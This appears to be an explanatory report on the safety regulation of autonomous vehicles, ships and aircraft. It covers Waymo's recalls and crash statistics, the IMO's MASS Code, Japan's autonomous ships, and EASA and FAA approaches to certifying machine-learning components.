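Waymo's school-bus recall began with a software update in August 2025. The company's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the update added a new method for predicting what other road users will do. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo gives this account in its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

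The feature had not caused this problem before. The company changed the prediction method, and the fault appeared in how another component used its output, so testing the prediction method alone could well have shown an improvement. Learned software is particularly prone to this kind of fault because retraining can change a network's outputs in situations the developers didn't intend to affect.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known incident on 22 September 2025. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October, after a Waymo car in Georgia drove around a stopped bus near children getting off. School Transportation News' *NHTSA investigates autonomous Waymo rides after illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo's fleet was then covering about 2 million miles a week, and that the agency thought the likelihood of earlier incidents was "high".

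On 30 October Waymo decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and by 17 November every affected car had it. Waymo did not decide on a recall until 2 December, so the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, required no further installation. It created a public record of the fix and gave the regulator Waymo's explanation.

But the repair may not have worked. School officials in Austin had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while pupils travel to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it would. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient. By 1 December, the company had received its 20th citation of the school year, according to an Austin school official in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation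 into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*.

More incidents followed on 12 and 14 January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, began its own inquiry. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it described the case. School Bus Fleet reports that six vehicles, not all of them Waymo's, passed the bus on 12 January.

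On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A mechanic can confirm that a car has a new brake hose by looking under it, but confirming that a driving fault is gone requires watching how the fleet behaves around many school buses. NHTSA took nearly a year to formally question this repair.

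Waymo has sometimes responded by restricting where its cars go. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a 40 mph road detected floodwater, slowed down and drove into it anyway. The same day, Waymo barred its cars from driving where and when faster roads were more likely to flood. Waymo calls this an interim remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In effect, it narrowed the operational design domain until it could improve the driving. NHTSA still required an amended report describing a final remedy.

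Waymo's trouble with roadworks has lasted longer. In April 2026 six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving, added mitigations and then resumed it. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Some had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and had updated them all by 29 June.

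It happened again in the autumn, when Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In another incident, a car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic.

California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, under both its deployment and driverless testing permits. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every other market, although the order did not apply there.

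Days later Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had fixed before filing. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo's remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

### How safe are the cars?

Despite these incidents, Waymo has a good overall record, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers by its own count. A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, covers fewer miles but gives more detail about the uncertainty. Published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, it compares crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with those of human drivers in the same areas.

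Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions (95 per cent confidence interval: 87 to 99 per cent). They had 85 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds that caused a suspected serious injury or a death (95 per cent confidence interval: 39 to 99 per cent). The second interval is much wider because serious crashes are rare, and a couple more or fewer would have changed the result a lot. Even a 39 per cent reduction would be a large benefit.

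Comparisons of this kind require researchers to estimate how many human crashes are missing from police records, because people don't report many minor ones. The researchers here also work for a company with an obvious interest in the answer. But outsiders can check the count of driverless crashes, because companies must report them to NHTSA, which publishes the reports. They can't calculate a crash rate from those reports alone, because the order doesn't require companies to report miles driven.

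Driverless cars have still driven too little for a reliable comparison of their death rate with that of human drivers. At the 2022 national rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 3.6 deaths in the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. By the 3/r rule described earlier, a fleet with no deaths over that distance could claim with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, slightly better than the national figure. A single death would raise that limit to about 1.7, which is above the national rate, so the fleet could no longer claim to be safer.

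The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes fast rural roads where Waymo doesn't drive. And any comparison depends on which deaths are counted. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco crashed into several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That death isn't evidence of how well Waymo drives, but a comparison of crash involvement would have to count such deaths for both Waymo and human drivers.

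Crash statistics also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman estimates that Waymo's cars commit school-bus violations at perhaps ten times the human rate. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis, and the estimate may be far off. But a car can be much safer than people overall and still be much worse at one particular task, such as responding to a stopped school bus, which nearly all human drivers understand.

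### What industry and the states want from the UN rules

The UN's new global regulation would add much of what the American system lacks, including a safety case and audits of the maker. In January 2026, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked the public whether the draft's requirements were feasible and beneficial, whether they conflicted with American standards, how they might affect innovation, and what data supported or challenged them.

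The Alliance for Automotive Innovation opposes any American version that conflicts with self-certification. It argues that manufacturers can't certify their own compliance with an undefined benchmark like the "competent and careful human driver". It would prefer that NHTSA put any paperwork requirements about safety management in a separate regulation, not in the vehicle standards. It also opposes adding a second reporting system alongside the existing crash-reporting order.

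AAMVA (2026), the association of state officials who license drivers and register vehicles, wants nearly the opposite. It asked NHTSA to require makers to submit safety cases for advance approval, with independent review and public summaries. It also proposed an international database of incidents and traffic violations, and graduated penalties up to temporary limits on operation.

AAMVA and the Alliance also disagree about traffic law. AAMVA wants an explicit requirement that cars obey every local rule. The Alliance accepts this as a design goal but says it can't work as a federal standard, because states and cities write the rules and many call for judgement. That is a fair point about drafting, but NHTSA already investigates cars for breaking state traffic laws, as it did over the school buses.

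The Alliance similarly complained that "behavioral competency" in the UN draft lacked a clear method of measurement. Five months later, Morrison chose the same concept as the basis for American driving tests. If NHTSA can devise objective tests for it, self-certification could cover how a car drives, without requiring a safety case. But a fixed list of tests would probably not have included a case where a car wrongly concludes that it is blocking a stopped school bus.

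Sidley predicts that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the UN text into American law.

### Is it better to act afterwards?

The main argument for acting after deployment is that, if Waymo's injury figures are even roughly right, human drivers would have hurt more people if its cars had been kept off the road until an authority approved every part of a safety case. Companies can also act fast under this system. Waymo restricted its cars within a day of the flood incident and didn't need approval for its school-bus update. Driving on real roads also reveals faults that an assessor might never have thought to look for.

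The argument against allowing driverless cars without prior approval is that the public bears the risk while the company learns. Construction workers and schoolchildren haven't agreed to take part in a trial. We also can't infer from Waymo's record how the next company will perform, since Cruise was allowed to operate under the same federal rules. Koopman asks how anyone can trust a company's claim to have fixed a fault after what he counts as two failed fixes, and whether outsiders should have a say in when its cars stop driving.

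Regulating after failures occur works best when they are frequent enough to notice, mild enough to tolerate and quick to correct. Driverless cars have driven past school buses often enough for the problem to be noticed, and so far nobody has been hurt. But this approach has depended partly on luck, because the same mistake could have killed a child the first time. It would work poorly for a fault that occurs rarely but affects thousands of cars at once.

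A stricter rule about restarting after a safety problem would preserve much of the American system's speed. California has let Waymo keep driving on city streets while it works on the freeway problem, but the company must satisfy the DMV before it returns to the freeways. In June, by contrast, Waymo resumed freeway driving within weeks of its recall, and by the autumn its cars were driving in closed lanes again.

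## What does the IMO's code ask of an autonomous ship?

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first rules for autonomous ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The code covers cargo ships that software or people ashore can operate, wholly or in part. To get a certificate, an owner must describe how the ship will operate, assess the risks and test the ship. The owner must also convince the flag State, the country where the ship is registered, that the ship is as safe as a conventional one.

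The Code describes the paperwork in some detail but leaves the standard of proof almost entirely to the flag State. It does not mention artificial intelligence, machine learning or training data, and it sets no numerical target for reliability.

### A voluntary code, for now

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026, but no government has to apply it. It supplements SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, which assumes that a ship has a crew on board. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), the Code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as they can. The Code does not cover passenger ships, warships or high-speed cargo craft.

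The Code's preamble reserves the term "MASS" for ships on which autonomous or remote technology augments or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do, so more automation doesn't by itself bring a ship under the Code. This boundary isn't very clear, because an ordinary autopilot also replaces a helmsman. In practice the flag State decides whether a ship falls under the Code, which applies only where that State considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

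IMO (2026) expects to adopt a binding version of the code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept the target.

In the meantime, governments are supposed to collect data on ships using the Code and identify what needs to change, during an "experience-building phase". The committee agreed to this phase in May, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how it would work. The committee left the framework, the reporting template and the specifications for a shared database to its next session, which runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). As of early December, ships can already sail under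 the Code, but governments have no agreed form for reporting what happens to them.

### Five steps to a certificate

Chapter 6 of the IMO's Code sets out five steps for approving an autonomous ship. An example could be a small container ship that sails between two neighbouring countries. Cameras and a trained network detect other vessels, software steers around them, and a master supervises from an office ashore.

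The first is preliminary design. The owner writes a concept of operations describing what the ship will do, which functions are autonomous, and who supervises them, and from where. The owner also submits early design documents, a high-level risk assessment and an "approval basis" containing the requirements the ship will have to meet.

The second is approval of that design. The owner now needs a full risk assessment and a summary of which tasks people will do and which software will do, in normal operation and in emergencies. Another document lists every point where the ship departs from existing rules and explains why the alternative is equally safe. The owner must also plan the tests, which should cover faults, fallback states and "incorrect and unexpected inputs". For the container ship, these inputs might include low sun on the water or dried salt on a camera lens.

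The third step is testing. IMO recommends model tests or simulations before full-scale testing, but simulation may not replace it. The fourth is final approval, for which the owner summarises the evidence and declares that the ship meets its approval basis. The fifth is operation. If the assumptions behind the approval change, the owner must repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. For example, a remote centre approved to control one ship may need a new review before it takes on a second.

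This resembles the safety case in the UN's vehicle rules, although the Code doesn't use that term. The vehicle rules are stricter about the form of the argument and require an independent review, whereas the Code only mentions third-party verification as a possibility. The Code also lets the steps overlap and allows the flag State to accept a different process.

A ship that passes assessment receives a safety certificate with a record attached. The record describes the ship's operations and limits, its departures from other rules and the remote centres that may control it. Each remote centre needs its own certificate for every ship it operates.

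The Code also allows provisional certificates, which let a ship begin operating before its full-scale test. Before one is issued, the owner must test the individual systems and the flag State must accept any simulation results. The certificate limits the trial to a stated period and area. The Code calls for extra protection during the trial, such as a mode of operation different from the one planned for later. Our container ship, for example, could carry a full crew for its first few months.

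At the May session, some delegates were unsure whether the flag State or the coastal State should issue these provisional certificates, and wanted this settled in the text before adoption. The adopted text assigns this to "the Administration", which in SOLAS means the government of the flag State. A coastal State may well dislike this, since another government would be certifying a partly tested ship for a trial off its shores. The resolution still gives the coastal State some protection, because it urges governments to help such ships operate only if they are satisfied that the ships comply, and allows for additional measures within their own jurisdictions.

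### Where may the ship sail?

The road rules set limits mainly through one concept, the operational design domain (ODD), while IMO uses two. Each autonomous system has its own ODD, and the ship as a whole has an operational envelope that includes them all. The envelope covers factors such as route, weather, traffic and radio coverage. IMO's framework for the concept of operations gives the example of a limit on the number of ships within six nautical miles.

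The distinction matters because a ship can often continue after one system reaches its limits. Suppose the camera-based detector's ODD requires two miles of visibility, and fog reduces visibility to one. The detector is now outside its ODD, but if the envelope allows the ship to continue slowly on radar with a remote operator watching, the ship is still within it. The Code calls this a degraded state.

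If the radar then fails as well, the ship leaves its envelope and must enter a predefined fallback state. If that doesn't work, the owner's contingency plans apply. Chapter 9 departs slightly from this scheme by using "fallback state" for continued operation at reduced performance, which chapter 8 would usually call a degraded state.

Choosing a fallback state is harder for a ship than for a car. A car that stops and applies its parking brake will stay where it is, but a ship that stops its engines will drift. It might anchor in shallow water but can't in the deep ocean, and an anchored ship could itself be a hazard in a busy channel. The Code therefore allows for several fallback states. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent option at any time. The owner must be able to test them.

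The Code requires each autonomous system to be able to detect whether it is within its ODD. A system can check wind speed or position fairly easily, but limits that come from a neural network's training are much harder to detect. If the training images contained almost no low wooden fishing boats, the detector may miss one on a clear, calm day, and nothing would trigger the degraded state because every measured condition would be inside the written ODD.

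### What does the Code require of software?

Chapter 10 contains eight software principles: proportionality, reliability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, accountability, robustness, controllability, and the prevention of unintended bias. They apply to all software, whether hand-written or trained on data, even though the list would suit a general statement of AI ethics and IMO described the Code as supporting "AI-enabled" ships.

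The most demanding requirement is in paragraph 10.4, under which software must be transparent and explainable "for all decision-making processes". Taken literally, this could rule out many neural networks. An engineer can show which part of an image influenced a detector, but that falls well short of explaining why the detector classified a distant shape as a wave and not a kayak.

The next sentence of the paragraph supports a milder reading. It describes the aim as giving the relevant personnel an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and how its developers built it, with auditable methods, data sources and design documents. On this reading, the owner of the container ship could comply by documenting the network's development and known weaknesses. This seems more workable, and flag States will probably adopt it. Training pictures are surely a data source, so an official could also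 cite 10.4 to ask where the pictures came from and which kinds of vessel they include, though the Code doesn't require anyone to ask.

Paragraph 10.6 requires software to perform consistently "in a variety of circumstances", and owners to test this throughout the software's life. The Code does not specify which circumstances or how consistent the software must be. One assessor might reasonably want detection rates for each type of vessel, at several distances, by day and night and in different sea states, while another might accept a few successful voyages.

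The controllability requirement is more detailed. Under 10.7, operators must be able to verify the accuracy of the system's output at any time and override it soon enough to minimise risk. To find out whether the detector has missed a boat, the operator has to look at some other view of the sea, such as radar or the raw camera picture, because a status light shows only that the detector is running.

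The code's only provision on bias is one sentence requiring software design to "prevent unintended bias". A trained detector will probably be better at detecting large steel ships than small wooden boats, and people in small boats are the most likely to die in a collision with a container ship. A flag State could sensibly use this sentence to require separate detection results for small craft, but the code has no definition of bias that would oblige it to.

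According to the committee's report, the first two parts of the Code, which include chapter 10, contain "prescriptive provisions", and only the third part is goal-based. "Prescriptive" doesn't fit chapter 10 very well. The chapter refers to several standards on software quality, functional safety and ship equipment, but they concern software or electronics in general. One of them, IEC 61508, sets numerical failure rates for safety-related electronics, but the Code lists it only as a reference and doesn't choose a rate from it.

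### How safe is a conventional ship?

The Code requires an autonomous ship to reach the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", and the flag State and the owner must agree on criteria for judging this. Conventional ships range from well-run new tankers to neglected old freighters with exhausted crews, so the benchmark depends heavily on which ships the flag State has in mind. The same problem arose with the UN's competent and careful driver.

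Accident statistics can't soon show whether autonomous ships are as safe as conventional ones. Suppose, for illustration, that comparable conventional ships have one serious collision per 1,000 ship-years. By the 3/r rule, it would take 3,000 ship-years without such a collision to show with 95 per cent confidence that autonomous ships do no worse. Four ships would need 750 years. With so few ships, approval will have to rest on tests of separate functions and on arguments about how the whole ship will behave.

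The Code requires that neither a fallback state nor an action to avoid a collision result in an "intolerable risk", but its definition of that term is circular. Paragraph 4.18 defines it as a level of risk that is "neither ... negligible nor tolerable". Engineers commonly sort risks into negligible, tolerable and intolerable, but somebody has to decide where one category ends and the next begins. The definition doesn't set those boundaries, so a State that tolerates a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of sinking a fishing boat and a State that tolerates one in a million could both apply the Code correctly.

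Flag States also decide what expertise the risk assessors need, how much analysis to repeat after a change, and whether to waive parts of the Code for a particular ship. They set the crew and remote staff each ship requires. This freedom is useful while the technology is new, because a harbour barge and an ocean-going tanker need different evidence. The committee also noted a concern that detailed requirements could become barriers to useful technology.

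But shipowners can largely choose where to register their ships, so they may choose a lenient flag State. The Code limits this a little, because a certificate lapses when a ship changes flag, and the new State must be "fully satisfied" before issuing another. Some flag States may also be unable to judge the evidence. Delegates at the May session pointed out that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee these ships.

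Flag States can delegate much of the work to classification societies, private organisations that write technical rules for ships and carry out inspections, generally at the shipowner's expense. The Code lets a recognised organisation of this kind issue certificates on a State's behalf. The societies' international association, IACS, proposed changes to the certificate forms in *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026) so that they would match the Code's requirements.

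This arrangement gives a small flag State access to engineers it could never employ itself. However, the details of what counts as enough evidence may end up in a classification society's private guidelines. If a ministry delegates the assessment because nobody there understands neural networks, it will also find it hard to check whether the society did it well.

### A human master, always ready

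The Code defines a process as autonomous if it can determine control actions "without human intervention" under specified conditions. It requires every ship to have a human master who is responsible for it at all times (8.7.3). The master may be ashore, but must be on board if anyone else is. Crew and remote operators must always be prepared to take over from the software (8.7.2). Paragraph 16.5 requires a simple, independent override that immediately gives them control of navigation.

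Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues that the code's requirement for human oversight seems to contradict its definition of an autonomous ship. Friedman, a law-of-the-sea specialist working from a late draft of the code, doubts that any function can be completely autonomous in practice under it.

The definitions are compatible. A navigation system can steer for hours without intervention while someone supervises it, just as an aircraft's autopilot can. The industry also seems to have accepted the more modest aim of supervised operation. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president at the American classification society ABS, reports that attention has moved from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones.

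The supervisor's task makes Friedman's doubt harder to answer. If the container ship is travelling at 15 knots and a small wooden boat lies one nautical mile ahead, the ship will reach it in four minutes. In that time the remote operator has to notice the boat, work out what else is around the ship, and take control while there is still room to turn. An alert operator could do this. But if the detector has missed the boat, no alarm will sound, and the operator will notice it only by watching the camera or radar picture closely. People find it very hard to stay attentive to a system that almost never makes a mistake. The Code covers this only briefly, in a provision that watchkeeping duties should maintain "operational attentiveness" (14.3).

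The Code calls for operators to have "ample time" to understand a situation before they assume responsibility (8.7.4), and to be able to take control immediately. The software can give them that time when it detects a problem early, such as a forecast storm or a failing engine, but not when it has failed to detect an obstacle.

A remote override also depends on the radio link. The Code requires the link to survive any single failure, and if it degrades too far, the ship should enter a fallback state. If nobody is aboard, the software must then operate the ship without the master being able to intervene. The master can therefore guard against some failures, but a flag State still needs evidence that the detector and the fallback state work.

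Owners have a commercial reason to have one team supervise several ships. Under the Code, only one master may be responsible for a ship at a time, but nothing expressly forbids that master from being responsible for a second ship as well. The Code requires a staffing plan for centres that operate several ships, and a flag State would have to consider what happens when two ships raise alarms at once.

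### Why are the collision rules hard to program?

Every ship has to follow the international collision regulations of 1972, known as COLREG. The MASS Code does not exempt autonomous ships, and 16.4.3 requires their navigation systems to have a means of complying with COLREG.

Part of this is easy to program. Let p be the other ship's position relative to ours, and v its velocity relative to ours. If both ships hold their course and speed, they will be closest after a time t, at a distance d:

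t = −(p · v) / |v|²

d = |p + vt|

Suppose our ship is heading north at 12 knots, and another ship, four nautical miles east and four north of ours, is heading west at the same speed. The relative position is (4, 4) and the relative velocity is (−12, −12). Then t = 96 / 288 = 1/3 hour and d = 0, so the ships will collide in 20 minutes unless one of them acts. Under the crossing rule, a powered vessel must keep out of the way of another on its starboard side, so our ship must give way.

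The first difficulty is that a ship's duties depend on what kind of vessel it meets. If the ship in the example came from the left, it would normally have to give way to ours. But if it were fishing, our ship would have to keep clear. By day, a vessel shows that it is fishing by hoisting two black cones, one above the other with their points together. If a learned detector missed the cones, correctly programmed steering software would do the wrong thing. So the owner needs evidence that the detector both finds ships and classifies them well, at a range that leaves time to act.

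Timing is another problem, because COLREG requires ships to act "in ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship" without defining either phrase in minutes or miles. A ship with the right of way must at first hold its course. It may act once it becomes apparent that the other ship isn't giving way, and it must act once the other ship can no longer avoid the collision alone. A program needs thresholds for these stages. If the ship acts too early, it may turn just as the other does, and if it waits too long, neither can avoid a collision. The right moment depends on the size of the ships, the depth of the water and the surrounding traffic.

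The rules for crossing and overtaking describe encounters between two vessels, but in a busy strait, a turn to starboard that solves one encounter can create another. COLREG covers such cases with a general duty to take any precaution required by the ordinary practice of seamen. It also allows a ship to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Experienced officers usually know what good seamanship requires, but they would struggle to write it all down. Courts and investigators often work out what it required in a particular case only after a collision.

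Developers could instead train software on recordings of human officers manoeuvring. The software might pick up some of the officers' unwritten practice, along with their bad habits, and nobody could check it against the rules line by line. Simulation can help, because ships' movements are much easier to simulate realistically than camera images of a rough sea. A developer can run many thousands of encounters and look for near misses. Someone still has to judge whether the ship's action in each encounter was good seamanship, and the Code adds little guidance. Under the Code, avoiding action must be timely, follow from an assessment of risk, and not create an intolerable risk elsewhere.

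### Which autonomous ships are already in service?

Japan has gone furthest in putting such ships into ordinary service. The Nippon Foundation, a private charity, began the MEGURI2040 programme in 2020 to deal with a shortage of seafarers and reduce accidents caused by human error. Its second stage uses four ships and two remote operation centres.

The first ship to be certified was the passenger ferry Olympia Dream Seto, which passed the national ship inspection in December 2025. The shipping company NYK (2026) describes the ferry's technology as equivalent to Level 4 in self-driving cars. ClassNK, Japan's classification society, certified the container ship Genbu as an autonomous vessel on 26 January 2026, and Genbu then passed the government's inspection, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026). On 27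 January, ClassNK certified the Hokuren Maru No. 2, which carries vehicles and trailers between Kushiro and Hitachi. It passed the government inspection on 9 February, according to its operator's parent company, "K" Line.

None of these approvals tested the MASS Code, which had not yet taken effect. The ferry is also outside the Code's scope because it carries passengers, and the other two ships work on domestic routes, whereas SOLAS mainly covers international voyages. The three cases show how one country approves autonomous vessels under its own law, with a classification society doing much of the technical assessment.

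The process has still resembled the Code's five steps. In March 2022, Bureau Veritas (2022), a French classification society, gave NYK and two of its group companies an "approval in principle" for an autonomous ship framework still in development. Such an approval covers a design on paper, much like the Code's preliminary approval. Engineers in the programme also used simulation during design. Genbu and the Hokuren Maru completed demonstration tests of autonomous navigation before certification, and the government's inspection came last.

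In April ClassNK gave Genbu the notation "AUTO-Nav2(All)". A notation is a mark in a ship's class record that describes its special features, and this one identifies a ship with an autonomous navigation system that ClassNK has approved (ClassNK, 2026). ClassNK had already published guidelines for automated and autonomous operation (MarineLink, *ClassNK Awards Autonomous Notation to Domestic Container Ship*, 2026).

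The Maritime Executive's *Japan and South Korea Advance Autonomous Navigation* calls Genbu's notation a "full autonomous notation", while Riviera's *ClassNK awards first MASS notation to coastal container ship* describes semi-autonomous voyages with the crew monitoring the ship's performance. The second description is closer to how Genbu operates. Its crew can correct the software, so an uneventful voyage is evidence about the crew and the software together. To learn how well the software would do alone, an assessor would need to know how often the crew intervened and what would have happened if it hadn't.

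Approval also applies to the navigation system as a whole. A port official can learn from the notation that ClassNK accepted the system, but not how often its sensors miss a small boat or which vessels its developers used to test it. These are the most important facts about a learned detector, and neither the notation nor the certificate form in the MASS Code has a place for them.

Service at sea could supply some of the missing evidence. The Hokuren Maru sails in northern waters where rough weather is common, and Mitsuyuki Unno, executive director of The Nippon Foundation, hopes data from its voyages will help in writing international rules (*Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships*). The MASS Code requires ships to keep records of automated decisions for at least 30 days and to give them to authorities on request. But a detector's worst mistakes may be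 failures to record a boat at all, so investigators will also need the original camera and radar data to find them.

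## What must a trained model prove before it flies?

The MASS Code leaves each flag State to decide how safe a ship must be. For airliners, American and European authorities decided decades ago that a system failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing can't demonstrate such a low rate, so for software the authorities rely mostly on evidence of how carefully developers specified, wrote and checked it.

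Developers can't produce some of that evidence for a neural network. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is writing a general replacement for it, while the FAA, its American counterpart, decides for each project what to accept instead. Both are starting with functions whose failure would do limited harm.

### Where does one in a billion come from?

Engineers first list each system's failure conditions, which are the ways it can fail and the effect each would have on the aircraft. A failed reading light doesn't affect safety, but losing every display of the aircraft's attitude in cloud could kill everyone on board. The more severe a condition is, the rarer it must be and the more strictly developers must work on any software that could cause it. The software standard, DO-178C, sets more objectives at each higher level of strictness.

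| Severity of the failure | Maximum rate per flight hour | Assurance level | DO-178C objectives | What the tests must cover in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | Every condition within a decision |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 (a guide only) | D | 26 | No requirement |
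| No safety effect | No limit | E | 0 | No requirement |

The top figure comes from accident records. When the authorities developed this approach, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, and failures of aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of them. New designs were to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. But nobody could check that total without analysing every system on the aircraft together. The authorities therefore assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

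10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

If an aircraft really had 1,000 such conditions, each just within its limit, the total would be ten times what the authorities intended.

Engineers can calculate whether a hardware design meets the limit, because makers can measure how often a pump or circuit board fails. If each of two independent pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The rules also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe, so airliners carry many duplicate parts. Duplicating a program doesn't help in the same way, because both copies make the same mistake on the same input.

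### Why the software standard judges the process

Software doesn't wear out. A program with an error fails whenever it receives an input that triggers the error, and works the rest of the time. Testing can't show that this happens less than once in a billion hours, so the authorities ask developers to meet the DO-178C objectives for the relevant level rather than provide a failure rate for software.

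Most of the objectives concern how developers work. Developers must plan the work, review the requirements, trace the code to those requirements and control every version. At level A, someone other than the author must check the work for 30 of the 71 objectives. No formula connects meeting these objectives to a failure rate of one in a billion hours. The standard relies on engineers' judgement that a team working this way will leave very few dangerous errors.

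The method also depends on the requirements being right. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software did what its requirements specified, but those requirements let a single faulty sensor trigger repeated nose-down commands. This weakness is more serious for a learned component because its training data supply part of the requirements.

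As explained earlier, a network's requirements can't be traced to its code, and code coverage becomes meaningless. The coverage rules show how much assurance is lost at the higher levels. Suppose a program lets the engines reverse only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. At level A, testers must show that changing either condition alone changes the result. The nearest equivalent to a condition in a network is a single unit. The most common units, called ReLUs, output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged, so each is either off or on. A handful of test inputs could switch every unit both ways. But the network's answer depends on the combination of units that are on, and 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 1 followed by 90 zeros.

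Many of the other objectives cause no difficulty. Developers can control versions of a network as they would any file. They can also predict its running time more easily than usual, because it does nearly the same arithmetic for every input.

### EASA's replacement: learning assurance

EASA's main guidance is its Concept Paper, whose second issue came out in March 2024. It proposes "learning assurance", a set of planned activities to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, cope with new data and remain robust.

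Suppose a company wants to certify a camera system that finds the runway and guides the pilot towards it. EASA has studied a visual landing system like this with Daedalean.

The company first defines the conditions in which the system will operate. EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and "operational design domain" (ODD) for those of the machine-learning part. For example, the operational domain might be daylight approaches to paved runways. The ODD would add conditions that affect the network, such as distance, viewing angle, the height of the sun and the runway's markings.

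Next the company collects the data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, objectives DM-07 and DM-08 cover data quality, including completeness, accuracy and correct labelling. To look for gaps, the company can divide the ODD into boxes, each covering a narrow range of every condition, and count the images in each. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes this as one of the approaches EASA suggests, and explains that complete coverage becomes very hard to show as conditions multiply. Six conditions with ten ranges each give a million boxes, and ten conditions give 10 billion. The company will never fill them all, so it has to argue that some combinations can't occur and that the network behaves smoothly between others.

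In the third step, training, the company must record which data, settings and tools produced each version, so that engineers can trace a fault to its source. If it wants credit for the training process, it must also qualify the training tools (LM-03). EASA would prefer applicants to rely little on those tools and focus on the fixed model that training produces.

The company then tests that model on data it did not use for training. Objective LM-04 calls for a quantified generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the model could do on new inputs than its results so far suggest. In the simplest version, the team tests a finished model on n images. If these are independent and drawn from the same conditions as real flights, the true error rate will, with 95 per cent confidence, exceed the measured rate by no more than

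ε = √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 10,000 images, ε is about 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million images. The images would have to be independent, but successive video frames of one landing are almost identical, so 10,000 frames might provide only as much information as a few dozen independent samples.

Even one error per million images is far more than aviation's targets allow. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so at that rate the network would make a mistake about every 28 hours. The rest of the system must therefore make individual mistakes harmless, for instance by rejecting a runway position that jumps 200 metres between frames. This works for isolated errors but not if low sun causes errors for ten seconds at a time.

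Robustness tests cover adverse conditions and small disturbances, such as image noise. Finally, the company converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer and shows that the conversion hasn't degraded the model (LM-06). If the company later changes that computer, it must work out which evidence to produce again.

EASA draws the whole process as a W. Conventional development is drawn as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. For machine learning, EASA adds a second V that covers data, training and model verification.

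Applicants also have to make the system explainable, which EASA treats as two tasks. Engineers and accident investigators need detail about how the model produces its results, while a pilot needs a short explanation in time to use it. For the landing camera, an engineer might study which parts of an image influenced the network, and the pilot might just see a warning that the estimate has become unreliable. The system must also record data for safety monitoring and investigations.

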